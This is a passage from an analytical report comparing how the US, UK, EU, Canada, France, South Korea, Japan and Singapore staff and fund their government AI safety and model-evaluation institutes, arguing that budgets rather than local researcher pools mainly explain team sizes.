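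Reuters also reports that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre that spring. Someone considering a job there in the autumn could not have known who would be in charge six months later, or perhaps which part of government they would be working for.

NIST's careers page showed no team hiring at the end of September, so few people outside the centre could have taken a job there. Work at the centre is in person, in Washington or San Francisco, so it cannot easily use experts who live in Boston or Seattle.

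The UK institute's team is more than three times as large as the US centre's, and this difference may already affect results. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. One would expect the larger team to find more, but this evidence is only suggestive because developers choose what to put in those documents and the centre may have reported its findings privately.

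### Why the larger cluster has the smaller team

The difference in funding explains nearly all of the present gap in staff numbers. Dividing the UK institute's £66 million by its 200 staff gives about £330,000 ($444,000) per person. At that cost, the US centre's $15 million would pay for 34 people, very close to its estimated size. If a fifth of the British money went on outside grants, the cost per person would be lower and $15 million would pay for 42, which is still roughly the centre's size.

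The supply of people explains very little. If the US centre wanted 100 technical staff, half of them with experience of large models, it would need 50 of the 560 to 3,360 American citizens in the Bay Area with that experience, or between 1.5% and 9%. For the UK institute, 50 people would be between 2.5% and 10% of London's whole relevant pool, before any citizenship rule. The American centre would need no larger a share of its local researchers than the British one, even after excluding perhaps half of them as non-citizens.

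The careers page supports this, although it is not proof. An organisation that has money but cannot find candidates normally keeps advertising its vacancies. The US centre had lost staff but listed no vacancies in any team, which looks much more like a shortage of funds or of permission to hire. A hiring pause while the administration reorganised the centre could also explain the lack of vacancies, but it would not point to a shortage of researchers in San Francisco either.

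Burns's case adds a little evidence for the same view. He had worked at a frontier developer and accepted a federal job, so the government had found the person it wanted, but it then sent him away.

The effect of hiring rules is harder to judge. Class approvals surely helped the UK institute, but it already had 23 researchers by Hogarth's February 2024 report, and its net growth was no faster afterwards. The approvals probably helped it keep growing as more people left. The US centre's fast route, direct hire, removes fewer obstacles, and the citizenship rule shrinks its pool of candidates. The centre has money for only about 34 people, so neither limitation has much effect on its total staff, though either could easily keep out a particular expert.

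Political instability affects staffing partly through the budget. Transformer reports that a procedural rule stopped the centre's supporters from raising the House bill above $20 million in June. Sponsors cannot overcome that limit by recruiting. Instability also makes the job less attractive, but nobody can measure this while the centre is not hiring.

Britain has had political change too, but every government since the institute began has continued to fund it. It started under Rishi Sunak and has continued under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, through a change of governing party and a new name. Its directors also changed less abruptly, since Ilott was promoted and stayed responsible for the institute. A change of leader is probably much less damaging when staff can see that the organisation will survive it.

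As a rough judgement, money accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference in staff numbers. Hiring rules and instability account for most of the rest, and the supply of people for almost none. These shares would change if Congress gave the centre as much as Britain gives its institute. Going from about 25 technical staff to 100 would take more than two years even at the British pace of almost three a month. The US centre would probably be slower because it can hire only citizens, has longer hiring procedures and currently has no permanent director.

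## Montreal, Toronto, Paris and Seoul

Even by the low estimates, Canada, France and South Korea each have at least 150 people with recent experience of large AI models. That is enough to staff an evaluation team of 20, and possibly a much larger one. Yet South Korea had only six technical evaluators in September 2026. Canada appears to have put more than half of its institute's first budget into university research, and France has divided the evaluation work among existing public bodies.

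These governments may have found too few evaluators, or they may not have tried to hire many. As with the US centre, unfilled vacancies would be the best sign of a shortage.

### Canada: money for professors

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in Montreal in November 2024 and announced a university research programme the same day (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the programme and funds academics across the country. Wolfe and colleagues write that CIFAR backed neural networks from 1983, when few others would, and later supported Geoffrey Hinton's work in Toronto.

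Three bodies share the work. Officials at the institute follow AI risks and deal with other governments. The National Research Council, the government's own laboratory, carries out technical projects that the government chooses. CIFAR funds university researchers, who mostly propose their own projects. The co-directors of its programme are Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems. Papernot's research is much closer to what a model evaluator does.

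Longterm Wiki's *Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2026) gives the institute's initial budget as C$50 million over five years, or about US$37 million. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) gives the budget of CIFAR's programme as C$27 million. If both amounts cover the same five years, CIFAR receives 54% of the money, and C$4.6 million a year remains for everything else. At C$250,000 per person, including pension and running costs, that would pay for about 18 people if the institute bought no computing and funded no projects at the National Research Council. The UK institute's yearly budget is about 12 times Canada's, even counting CIFAR's share.

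In June 2026, the government promised the institute another C$50 million in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) to help it track new risks, do more technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) gives the strategy's total as C$2.3 billion, so the institute's new money is about 2% of it.

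If the new money were spread over five years and spent inside government, the amount outside CIFAR would rise to C$14.6 million a year, enough to pay for up to 58 people. If half of them needed experience with large models, the institute would have to recruit between 4% and 19% of the people in Toronto and Montreal who have it. At the top of that range, Canada could run out of candidates before it had spent the money. The government could also pass much of the new money on to universities again, in which case it would not learn whether there are enough candidates.

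### What Mila and Vector supply

Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto mainly supply professors and the people they train. CIFAR helps fund both institutes through its AI chairs, which support academics and their laboratories there and at Amii, their counterpart in Edmonton. The Logic (2026) reported that in May 2026 CIFAR committed the last C$24 million of its C$162.2 million for chairs to 42 professors at nine universities, bringing the total to 143 chairs. Swensrude says the new strategy will fund about 70 more.

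Most of these people do not work on safety, since the chairs cover AI research in general. Many of their students are probably heading for jobs in business. Vector supports 28 master's programmes across Ontario, and Wolfe and colleagues report that more than 30 companies have helped finance it. Wolfe and colleagues also found that Canadian banks resist matching what foreign rivals pay AI staff, which should make a government salary a little easier to accept in Toronto.

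The money specifically for safety is much smaller. CIFAR announced its first ten grants in June 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*) and awarded C$2.4 million over the year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). The co-directors told Lowey that they wanted to build a community of safety researchers. They planned to start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten human survival.

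Canada also pays into a research fund that the UK institute leads. The fund supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian institute and CIFAR would join the fund. CIFAR has committed C$1 million, and four Canadian projects can each receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If all four received the maximum, the money would last about 18 months.

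### Could funded professors test a model in two weeks?

If a developer offered the Canadian institute a new model two weeks before release, a professor with a C$165,000 grant would probably not be able to test it in time. The professor might employ one postdoctoral researcher and a student or two. The team would already have agreed to study a particular question over a year or more, and the students would have theses to finish. Before they could use the model, the university's lawyers would have to accept the developer's secrecy terms, and someone would have to find enough computing power. The researchers would also want to publish their results, which the developer might not allow.

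Research grants alone do not build a team that can test a model at short notice, but they pay for methods that evaluators elsewhere can use and for training people whom the government could hire later. A grant may also be the better choice for a question that takes a long time to answer, such as whether a certain kind of safeguard can ever resist a patient attacker.

The government could pay researchers to stay available for tests. If ten researchers each kept a fifth of their working time free, each could give ten weeks a year, enough for five two-week tests. At a full-time rate of C$165,000 per researcher, this would cost C$330,000 a year, plus computing. The institute would still need some evaluators of its own, but six or eight good people would be enough, and Canada can afford them on its original budget.

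For now, Canada is turning to Britain for help with testing. The two governments renewed their partnership in October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes it as combining Canadian research with British expertise in evaluation. The two countries' institutes will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. An exchange might improve Canada's testing ability more than another round of grants, because a researcher who spends six months working on tests in London learns parts of the job that aren't covered in published work.

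However, relying on Britain also means depending on its access to new models. When the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute in autumn 2026, any Canadian working there would have had none to test either.

Hiring more evaluators would not by itself give Canada access to models. *AI for All, Details to Follow* (Geist, 2026) points out that the government plans no AI-specific regulation, so the institute has to rely on developers' consent. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) notes that the most capable models are often unreleased, and argues that Canada and the EU should use their Montreal summit to demand visibility together. A small institute is in a weak position to ask alone, because a developer gains little from giving early access to people who cannot find its model's faults before release.

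### France: existing bodies working together

France chose a structure that needs almost no recruitment. INESIA opened on 31 January 2025 and brings together four public bodies, as LNE (2025) explains:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into systems and has staff who already hold security clearances.
- Inria does computer-science research and can hire foreign scientists.
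- LNE, the national testing laboratory, measures whether products perform as they should.
- PEReN, a small unit of data scientists, helps French regulators study digital platforms.

The people who do INESIA's work keep their existing employers, so its capacity depends on how much of their time these four bodies give it, which a staff list would not show. If each body assigned five people for half their time, INESIA would have 20 people but the equivalent of ten full-time evaluators, and all 20 would also have other work to do for their own managers.

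LNE has the longest record of testing. It says it has specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images or control robots. Britain had nothing like this when it set up its taskforce in 2023. Most of those evaluations must have involved narrow systems, though, because general-purpose chatbots have existed for only a few of those years. Someone who has tested speech recognition for a decade knows how to build a fair set of test questions and estimate the error in a score, but may not know how to get a language model to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network.

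ANSSI's work around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 shows a strength of the French approach. The agency ran an exercise in which AI and cybersecurity specialists practised responding to a cyberattack on an AI system. According to ANSSI (2025), the exercise built on a risk analysis it had led with experts from Inria, LNE, PEReN, the privacy regulator CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency. Nineteen countries signed the analysis. A new institute could not have gathered that group in its first few weeks. But the participants were testing their own procedures, which takes quite different skills from testing a model.

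The main weakness of the French structure is probably that it is slow. When a new model arrives, someone has to persuade several organisations to release people at once and agree on who writes the report. A joint programme can solve this by naming people in advance, but the organisations have to accept that they will sometimes lose those people for two weeks.

### Have Mistral and the Paris laboratories supplied people?

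The best-known moves have been from public research to industry. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, did his doctorate at Inria and then worked for Google DeepMind in Paris. He founded Mistral in 2023 with two researchers from Meta's Paris laboratory. It is unclear whether anyone from Mistral, Meta or DeepMind has since gone to work on INESIA's evaluations.

INESIA's structure makes such a move rather awkward. An engineer at Mistral who wanted to test models for the government would need a job at Inria, ANSSI, LNE or PEReN, on that body's pay scale, and then an assignment to INESIA's work, whereas an engineer in London can apply directly to an evaluation team. Some people would manage this, but nobody has a strong reason to recruit them because INESIA is built on existing staff.

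Mistral may be more useful to INESIA as a source of models. The company has released many of its models for anyone to download, so French evaluators can study and fine-tune them without asking permission. They could learn a lot about how to evaluate models this way, but they would still need access to the strongest American models to know what those can do.

France had money for a larger team. It invested €1.1 billion in the 2023–2025 phase of its AI strategy, according to an official report on the website Vie publique, but that phase aimed to spread AI through the economy. A hundred evaluators at €150,000 each would have cost €15 million a year, or about 4% of that phase's average yearly spending. France also needed its own team less than Britain did, because the EU AI Office supervises developers for the whole EU.

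### South Korea: six evaluators beside the industry

South Korea did plan to build a team. ETRI, the state electronics laboratory, lists the country's AI Safety Institute as one of its divisions. In October 2024 the government said the institute would have three research divisions, for safety policy, evaluation and technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. A month later, Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that the institute had started with fewer staff than planned.

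| Date | Who the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ETRI staff planned for the opening, besides secondees | 10 |
| November 2024 | ETRI staff actually assigned | 8 |
| January 2025 | staff planned | 18 |
| Later | staff planned in the long run | about 30 |
| September 2026 | technical evaluators actually at work | 6 |

The figure for 2026 comes from a Korean newspaper report, Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026), which compares South Korea's six staff with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The American figure fits the estimate of about 30 for the US centre. The British figure covers the whole institute, so its technical staff of just over 100 is the fairer comparison.

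The plan for 30 staff is not a fair comparison for the six evaluators either, because it covered all three divisions. An equal split would have given evaluation about ten people, so South Korea is perhaps four evaluators short of its own plan, and the team is small mainly because the government planned a small one.

The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, is a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, and its first staff came from ETRI. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reported that the head of ETRI suggested Ha Jung-woo for the job in June 2024. Ha, who ran an AI research centre at the internet company Naver, had more experience than Kim of building large models. Ha instead joined the government in 2025 as the president's senior secretary for AI.

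The institute is close enough to Seoul's researchers that distance is not the problem. It opened in Pangyo, a technology district just outside Seoul, although ETRI's headquarters are in Daejeon, about 140 kilometres south of the capital. Kakao is based in Pangyo, Naver is a few kilometres away, and southern Seoul is about 15 minutes away by underground. Few evaluation teams have so many model developers within commuting distance. The institute also signed an agreement with 24 companies, universities and research bodies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

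Kim said the institute's purpose was to help those companies. He said it was not a regulator and promised that safety rules would not obstruct them. That may explain why 24 organisations were willing to sign. It also suggests that the government saw the institute partly as a service for Korean developers, and providing that service takes fewer people than investigating the world's strongest models.

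### South Korea's budget

The institute expected to grow in 2026. Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that it would use a sharp increase in funding to expand its testing capacity and work more closely with partners such as Scale AI. Some of that money may well have gone to contractors, software and computing, but the increase did not produce a large in-house team. Edaily reported in September 2026 that the institute was also far behind its British, American and Japanese counterparts in budget and computing power.

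The science ministry proposes to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI models, computing and data in 2027, and 27.4 billion won (about $19 million, at 1,450 won to the dollar) on safety and trust. Lee Ju-hee, a governing-party member of parliament, obtained these figures, which 박 (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The safety and trust budget has to cover work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments as well as safety tests and red-teaming, so the institute can receive only part of it.

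Spending on safety is due to rise by 36%, which implies that it was about 20 billion won in 2026. Spending on performance and infrastructure is due to rise by 116%. It was 36 times spending on safety in 2024 and would be 224 times as much in 2027. This comparison is a little unfair, because chips cost far more than evaluators and the two don't need equal budgets. It is more useful to compare each budget with the cost of a team. If an evaluator costs a total of 150 million won a year, a team of 50 would need 7.5 billion won. That is over a quarter of the safety budget but only about 0.1% of the budget for performance and infrastructure, so South Korea can clearly afford the team.

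The government is also considering a much larger project to build a frontier model, with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion from private investors, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The chosen developers would get more than 10,000 advanced chips, compared with about 1,000 per company in an existing programme. If the project goes ahead, they will compete for the engineers the institute needs. This would raise evaluators' pay, though the project would also train more evaluators.

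Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026) reported in October that, in response to the criticism, South Korea's science ministry would announce new safety measures in December.

### A failed recruitment in Seoul

The best evidence that South Korea might struggle to hire comes from a different team, led by a former vice-president of Kakao, which the science ministry set up in July 2026 to build AI services for the public. The ministry tried to recruit 26 specialists from industry but chose only 11. Four of them withdrew, so it expects to appoint seven, according to 서 (2026), in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*.

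Low pay may have put people off. For 23 of the 26 jobs, the usual salary limit was below 100 million won (about $69,000). AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of 107 million won in early 2025, and some at large companies make about 200 million with bonuses. This gap between government and industry pay is smaller than in San Francisco. Applicants also had good reason to wonder how long the jobs would last, because the unit's work overlaps with existing services and opposition politicians want to cancel its entire budget for 2027.

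The safety institute could probably do somewhat better. In 2024 the government in effect removed the salary cap at state research institutes by letting them spend income from their patents and other technology on staff. Asia Business Daily reports that ETRI benefits most. ETRI could use that income to pay a few red-teamers well, although the engineers whose work earned it might object. Researchers may also prefer testing unreleased models to building a chatbot for government forms.

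If the institute had advertised 24 more evaluation jobs and filled them at the ministry's poor rate of 27%, it would have gained six or seven people and doubled its team.

Other Korean agencies have also added AI duties without adding people. The National Information Society Agency helps apply the country's rules on "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in hiring, lending and medicine. All eight staff responsible for this also have other duties, and the agency's plan allots about 30% of their work to it, according to 최 (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. That equals fewer than three full-time staff. Applying these rules does not take frontier experience, so a shortage of machine-learning researchers cannot explain the low staffing. The agency's head said he would consider adding staff.

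### A shortage of people or a choice?

| | Canada | France | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | fund university research | coordinate existing bodies | small team in a state laboratory |
| Money | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million more promised | mostly the members' own resources, it seems | part of a 27.4 billion won safety budget proposed for 2027 |
| In-house evaluators | about 18 at most on the first budget, by the estimate above | part of the staff of four bodies | 6 |
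| Local pool with relevant experience | 150–700 | 200–800 | 200–900 |

In 2025 all three countries took part in a joint exercise, led by Singapore, that tested whether the safeguards of two openly downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, worked in ten languages. The evaluators needed a common method and fluent speakers of each language, but not special access or a fast response, so the exercise is weak evidence that any of these governments could repeat what the UK institute did with Mythos Preview.

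France's small commitment looks almost entirely like a choice rather than a result of its local talent pool. The government designed INESIA around people it already employed, so it did not have to find out whether Parisian researchers would accept a public salary. It might have failed to recruit them if it had tried.

Canada also had a choice, although its first budget limited its options. The government sent more than half of the money to CIFAR, building on what Canada already did well. The rest could have paid for perhaps 18 people. Nine of them might have needed experience with large models, and those nine would be between 1% and 6% of the pool in Toronto and Montreal. A talent shortage can therefore hardly explain the decision, though it could slow Canada down if it wanted a team of 60, particularly because senior people are scarce in Toronto.

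South Korea is the least certain case. The ministry's failure to fill 26 jobs shows that public employers in Seoul can run out of willing candidates quickly, even with several large developers nearby. Yet six evaluators, of whom perhaps three need experience with large models, would make up at most 1.5% of the local pool, even by the lowest estimate. The government planned for about ten evaluators and gave safety 0.3% of its science ministry's budget. The government's choices probably explain at least two-thirds of the gap between six people and a team of 50, and most of the rest is probably because few candidates accept the pay offered.

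These choices may be sensible for a medium-sized country. If Britain tests a model thoroughly and shares its results, a second full team in Ottawa or Paris might add little, while a new method from Mila or Inria could improve everyone's tests. The case for a national team is stronger when allies cannot share their results, or when the model comes from a local developer that foreign evaluators have no reason to examine. South Korea has the strongest case of the three when it comes to local developers, because several of its companies train large models and its government wants to pay for a bigger one.

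Canada could soon provide better evidence about the supply of talent. If it uses the new C$50 million to advertise 30 evaluation jobs and fills most of them within a year, the talent was already available in Toronto and Montreal. If it fills only eight, in line with Seoul's result, there is a real shortage at the salaries Canada offers, and more money for professors will not fix it soon.

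## Comparison cases: Brussels, Tokyo and Singapore

London and the Bay Area differ in money, rules and politics as well as talent, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of local researchers. Brussels is a useful third case because the EU built a team there with almost no AI industry nearby. Tokyo has a very large technology workforce but a small institute, and Singapore has unusually many AI researchers for its population.

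### Brussels: a team without a cluster

The EU AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its AI safety unit had 38 people, which probably makes it larger than the whole US centre, and its regulation and compliance unit had 34. Brussels has universities, but no company there trains leading models, so the office would have one of the smallest teams if local talent determined team size.

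Not all 38 are model evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That implies between 20 and 38 technical people, and some of the cybersecurity specialists may never have worked on a language model. Virkkunen put the unit at over 40, while *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. Staff joining and leaving could explain differences this small.

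The office can staff a unit in Brussels because it recruits from the whole EU. No one has published an EU total of AI researchers comparable to Zeki's national figures, but Stanford HAI counts 22.4 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people in Italy. At that rate, the EU's 450 million people would include about 100,000 of them. Europeans who live elsewhere can apply too. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025), the safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK institute in 2025.

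The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit. Its safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, a digital policy specialist, got the job (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 20 months later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

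The office also missed its wider hiring target. Transformer reported that it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of 2025. By July 2026 it had grown by about 20. Departures may explain part of the shortfall, and the 35 posts were not all technical. Still, this looks much more like difficulty finding people than anything at the US centre, which was not advertising any jobs.

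Several causes could be responsible. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, which is low even for a government evaluation team, although EU staff pay little tax. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens could apply, and there was informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface added that Europe's specialists tend to live in cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam rather than Brussels. Only that last point concerns the local cluster. The recruits from Oxford and the UK institute suggest that some people will accept a job in Brussels if they want the work.

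### Temporary contracts and outside contractors

The AI Office hopes to hire about 40 more people in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) says that the posts depend on the 2027 budget and that the Commission can cancel them, although ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the office as already expanding by 38. The posts are for lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technologists. If half go to technologists, the office would gain about 20 technologists.

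The terms are not very attractive to someone with other offers. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants need a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a working knowledge of a second, which would exclude some Irish engineers but few Germans. They register in a central database, and the office may then invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test or an interview. Passing does not guarantee a job. A general multiple-choice test is also a poor way to find the people the office wants, who have trained large models, attacked safeguards or studied how models work internally.

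Contractors fill some of the gap. In 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help assessing the most serious risks from AI models (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025). If an experienced researcher costs €150,000 a year, that would pay for 20 people for three years, which is substantial next to a unit of 38.

Much of this expertise comes from outside the EU. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the part of the contract that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI, a research non-profit based in Berkeley, will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. One of its partners is SecureBio, an American non-profit that had already won a contract from the US centre for similar tests (SecureBio (2026)). The AI Office could not employ most of these people because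 of their citizenship, but it can buy their work, which makes its location less important.

The office may need a much larger team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has recruited a few dozen people from across Europe, but it has not tried to recruit 100 technical staff, and its record so far suggests that this would take years.

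### Tokyo: many engineers and a small institute

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, before Canada, France or South Korea opened theirs. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts its staff at about 30 in March 2026, including part-timers. They worked in six teams, and only the technology and security teams had work close to model evaluation. The others handled planning, guidelines, international standards and business uses. If the teams were equal in size, about ten people were evaluators.

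The secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Twelve ministries and five public organisations take part in the institute's work, and four of those organisations are research bodies, including RIKEN, the national research laboratory. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and says the arrangement makes quick decisions difficult, partly because its members have different rules for handling information. That would be a serious problem in a two-week test of a secret model. The institute does not say how many of its 30 staff are on loan. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo (Japan AI Safety Institute (2026)).

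Tokyo probably has enough people for a larger team. NTT, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI all train language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in the city. No comparable count of Japanese AI researchers is available, but if Japan had as many per head as South Korea, the total would be about 14,000. If 1% to 4% of them had recent experience with large models, as assumed for Paris, the pool would be 140 to 560 people.

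The institute attributes its small size to a worldwide shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil-service pay. The pay limits probably do put people off, but the institute's purpose also explains its size. Until 2026 it mainly wrote guides and built tools for businesses, including an open-source evaluation tool released in September 2025. It plans to start building a system for testing whether people could misuse frontier models, but it has not begun such tests and so does not need 50 red-teamers.

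A Japanese cabinet plan from December 2025 called for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately, and the prime minister has suggested matching Britain with around 200 (JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*). Doubling would require perhaps ten more evaluators, or 2% to 7% of the estimated pool. Matching Britain's 100 technical staff, half of them with experience of large models, would require 9% to 36% of the pool, so Tokyo could well run short of candidates before reaching that number.

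### Singapore: a high rate and a small total

Singapore and Switzerland lead the world with about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, according to Stanford HAI. But Singapore has only about 6.1 million people, so this rate amounts to roughly 6,700 authors and inventors, a small pool for a government to recruit from. South Korea has almost the same total, with more than eight times the population.

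Counts of Singapore's AI workforce depend heavily on definitions. BABL AI's *Singapore Commits Over S$1 Billion to National AI R&D Plan* reports that Singapore set a target in 2023 of more than tripling its number of AI practitioners to 15,000, which implies a starting number below 5,000. That is smaller than the 6,700 authors and inventors counted for 2025, even though practitioners ought to be the broader group. Growth might account for some of the difference, but the two counts probably cover different people.

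Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. A S$50 million grant has funded the centre since October 2022 and runs for five years, according to The Edge Singapore. That is S$10 million (about US$7.4 million) a year. If each person costs S$250,000 a year, the grant would cover at most 40 people across the centre, and the institute can have only part of the money because the centre also researches other digital trust technologies. Neither the centre nor the institute appears to publish a staff number.

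A small team can still do useful tests. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) reports that Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model and the EU had not. Singapore also runs an international red-teaming challenge, which Japan's institute joined in January 2026, bringing private security companies with it. A government that organises a shared exercise gets help from other countries' evaluators without hiring them.

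A large permanent team would be much harder to staff. If 1% to 4% of Singapore's researchers have experience of large models, the pool is about 70 to 270 people. A team of 20 that needed ten of them would take 4% to 14% of the pool. A team of 100 that needed 50 would take 19% to 71%, which is unrealistic without recruiting abroad. Singapore is therefore the clearest case where the number of local researchers would limit a government that wanted a team as large as Britain's.

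### Eight governments compared

The table counts technical staff where possible. The EU and Japanese researcher totals are the rough calculations above, and France is also included in the EU total. The relevant pool is the Bay Area for the United States, London for Britain, the whole EU for the AI Office, and Toronto and Montreal combined for Canada.

| Government | AI researchers | Relevant pool | Technical evaluation staff | Yearly budget (US$) | Staff per 1,000 researchers |
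|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 1,400–5,600 | about 25 | $15 million | 0.1 |
| EU | about 100,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 20–38 | no yearly figure | 0.2–0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 500–2,000 | just over 100 | $89 million | 2.9 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 150–700 | at most about 18 | about $7 million | at most 0.6 |
| France | 18,820 | 200–800 | no figure | no figure | unknown |
| Japan | about 14,000 | 140–560 | about 10 | no figure | 0.7 |
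| Singapore | about 6,700 | 70–270 | no figure | part of $7 million | unknown |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 200–900 | 6 | part of $14 million | 1.0 |

Five governments have a usable staff estimate. In order of number of researchers, they are the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. The order by technical staff is the same, except that Britain and the United States swap places, if the EU's team is slightly larger than the American one. The rank correlation is 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. But if the five teams were assigned to the five governments at random, the rankings would agree at least this well about one time in six.

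The last column is more informative because it shows that the number of researchers doesn't determine the size of the team. If it did, each government would have roughly the same number of evaluators per 1,000 researchers, but Britain has about 25 times as many as the United States. Even South Korea, with six evaluators, has more per researcher than the US or the EU.

Budgets match team sizes much better, where the figures exist. The UK institute and the US centre each employ roughly two people per million dollars of budget, counting staff of all kinds. South Korea has a smaller team and a smaller budget than either. All three are in the expected order, but this would happen by chance one time in six, so the order alone is no better evidence than before. The nearly equal ratios in Britain and the United States are more persuasive.

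Brussels can be compared with the UK and US only on start-up funding. Transformer gives £100 million ($135 million) for the UK institute and €46.5 million ($55 million) for the EU's AI Office, while the US centre began with $10 million. Ranking the three by funding again gives the same order as ranking them by number of technical staff. However, the AI Office also writes guidance, enforces rules and promotes AI research, so its evaluators received only a share of the money.

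One objection to all these budget comparisons is that salaries are a large part of the budget, so a bigger team will nearly always have a bigger budget, whatever the government's reason for wanting a bigger team. A team that recruits well may also find it easier to ask for more money, though in Britain, at least, the money came before nearly all of the researchers.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

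Counts of the same team can differ by a factor of two. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists about 60 staff at the US centre, 200 at the UK institute and 60 at the EU AI Office. The EU figure is less than half the office's published total, and might refer to the safety and compliance units, which together had 72 people in July. The US figure is about double the 30 and 34 in other reports. It may include guests and borrowed staff, or date from before some staff left. If the US centre had 50 technical staff, its technical staff per 1,000 researchers would rise to 0.2, still less than a tenth of the UK figure.

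Even a government's own staff total can be a poor guide to its capacity to test models. The European Commission includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants in its figure for the AI Office. Transformer reported that the UK institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. By mid-2026 it had about 200, more than 100 of them technical, so its capacity to test models had probably grown even though its total staff had fallen.

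The missing headcounts also bias the comparison. France, Canada and Singapore rely heavily on universities or existing public bodies, which is partly why they have no clear staff number. Most of the five governments with usable estimates set out to build a team. If France and Canada each have only a few full-time evaluators, including them would weaken the match between researcher and staff numbers, because both have more researchers than Japan or South Korea.

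### What a few cases can settle

A government can gather a few dozen specialists without a machine-learning cluster nearby, as Brussels did. The Bay Area case shows that even a huge cluster does not guarantee a large team. However, we cannot tell from these eight cases how much a local cluster helps a government that is already willing to pay.

The UK institute in London went from one technical researcher to over 30 in its first year, while the EU's safety unit in Brussels took about two years to reach 38 people. Having DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge nearby may have helped the UK institute, but it also offered higher pay, accepted more nationalities and had researchers assess the applicants. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of its faster growth was due to location.

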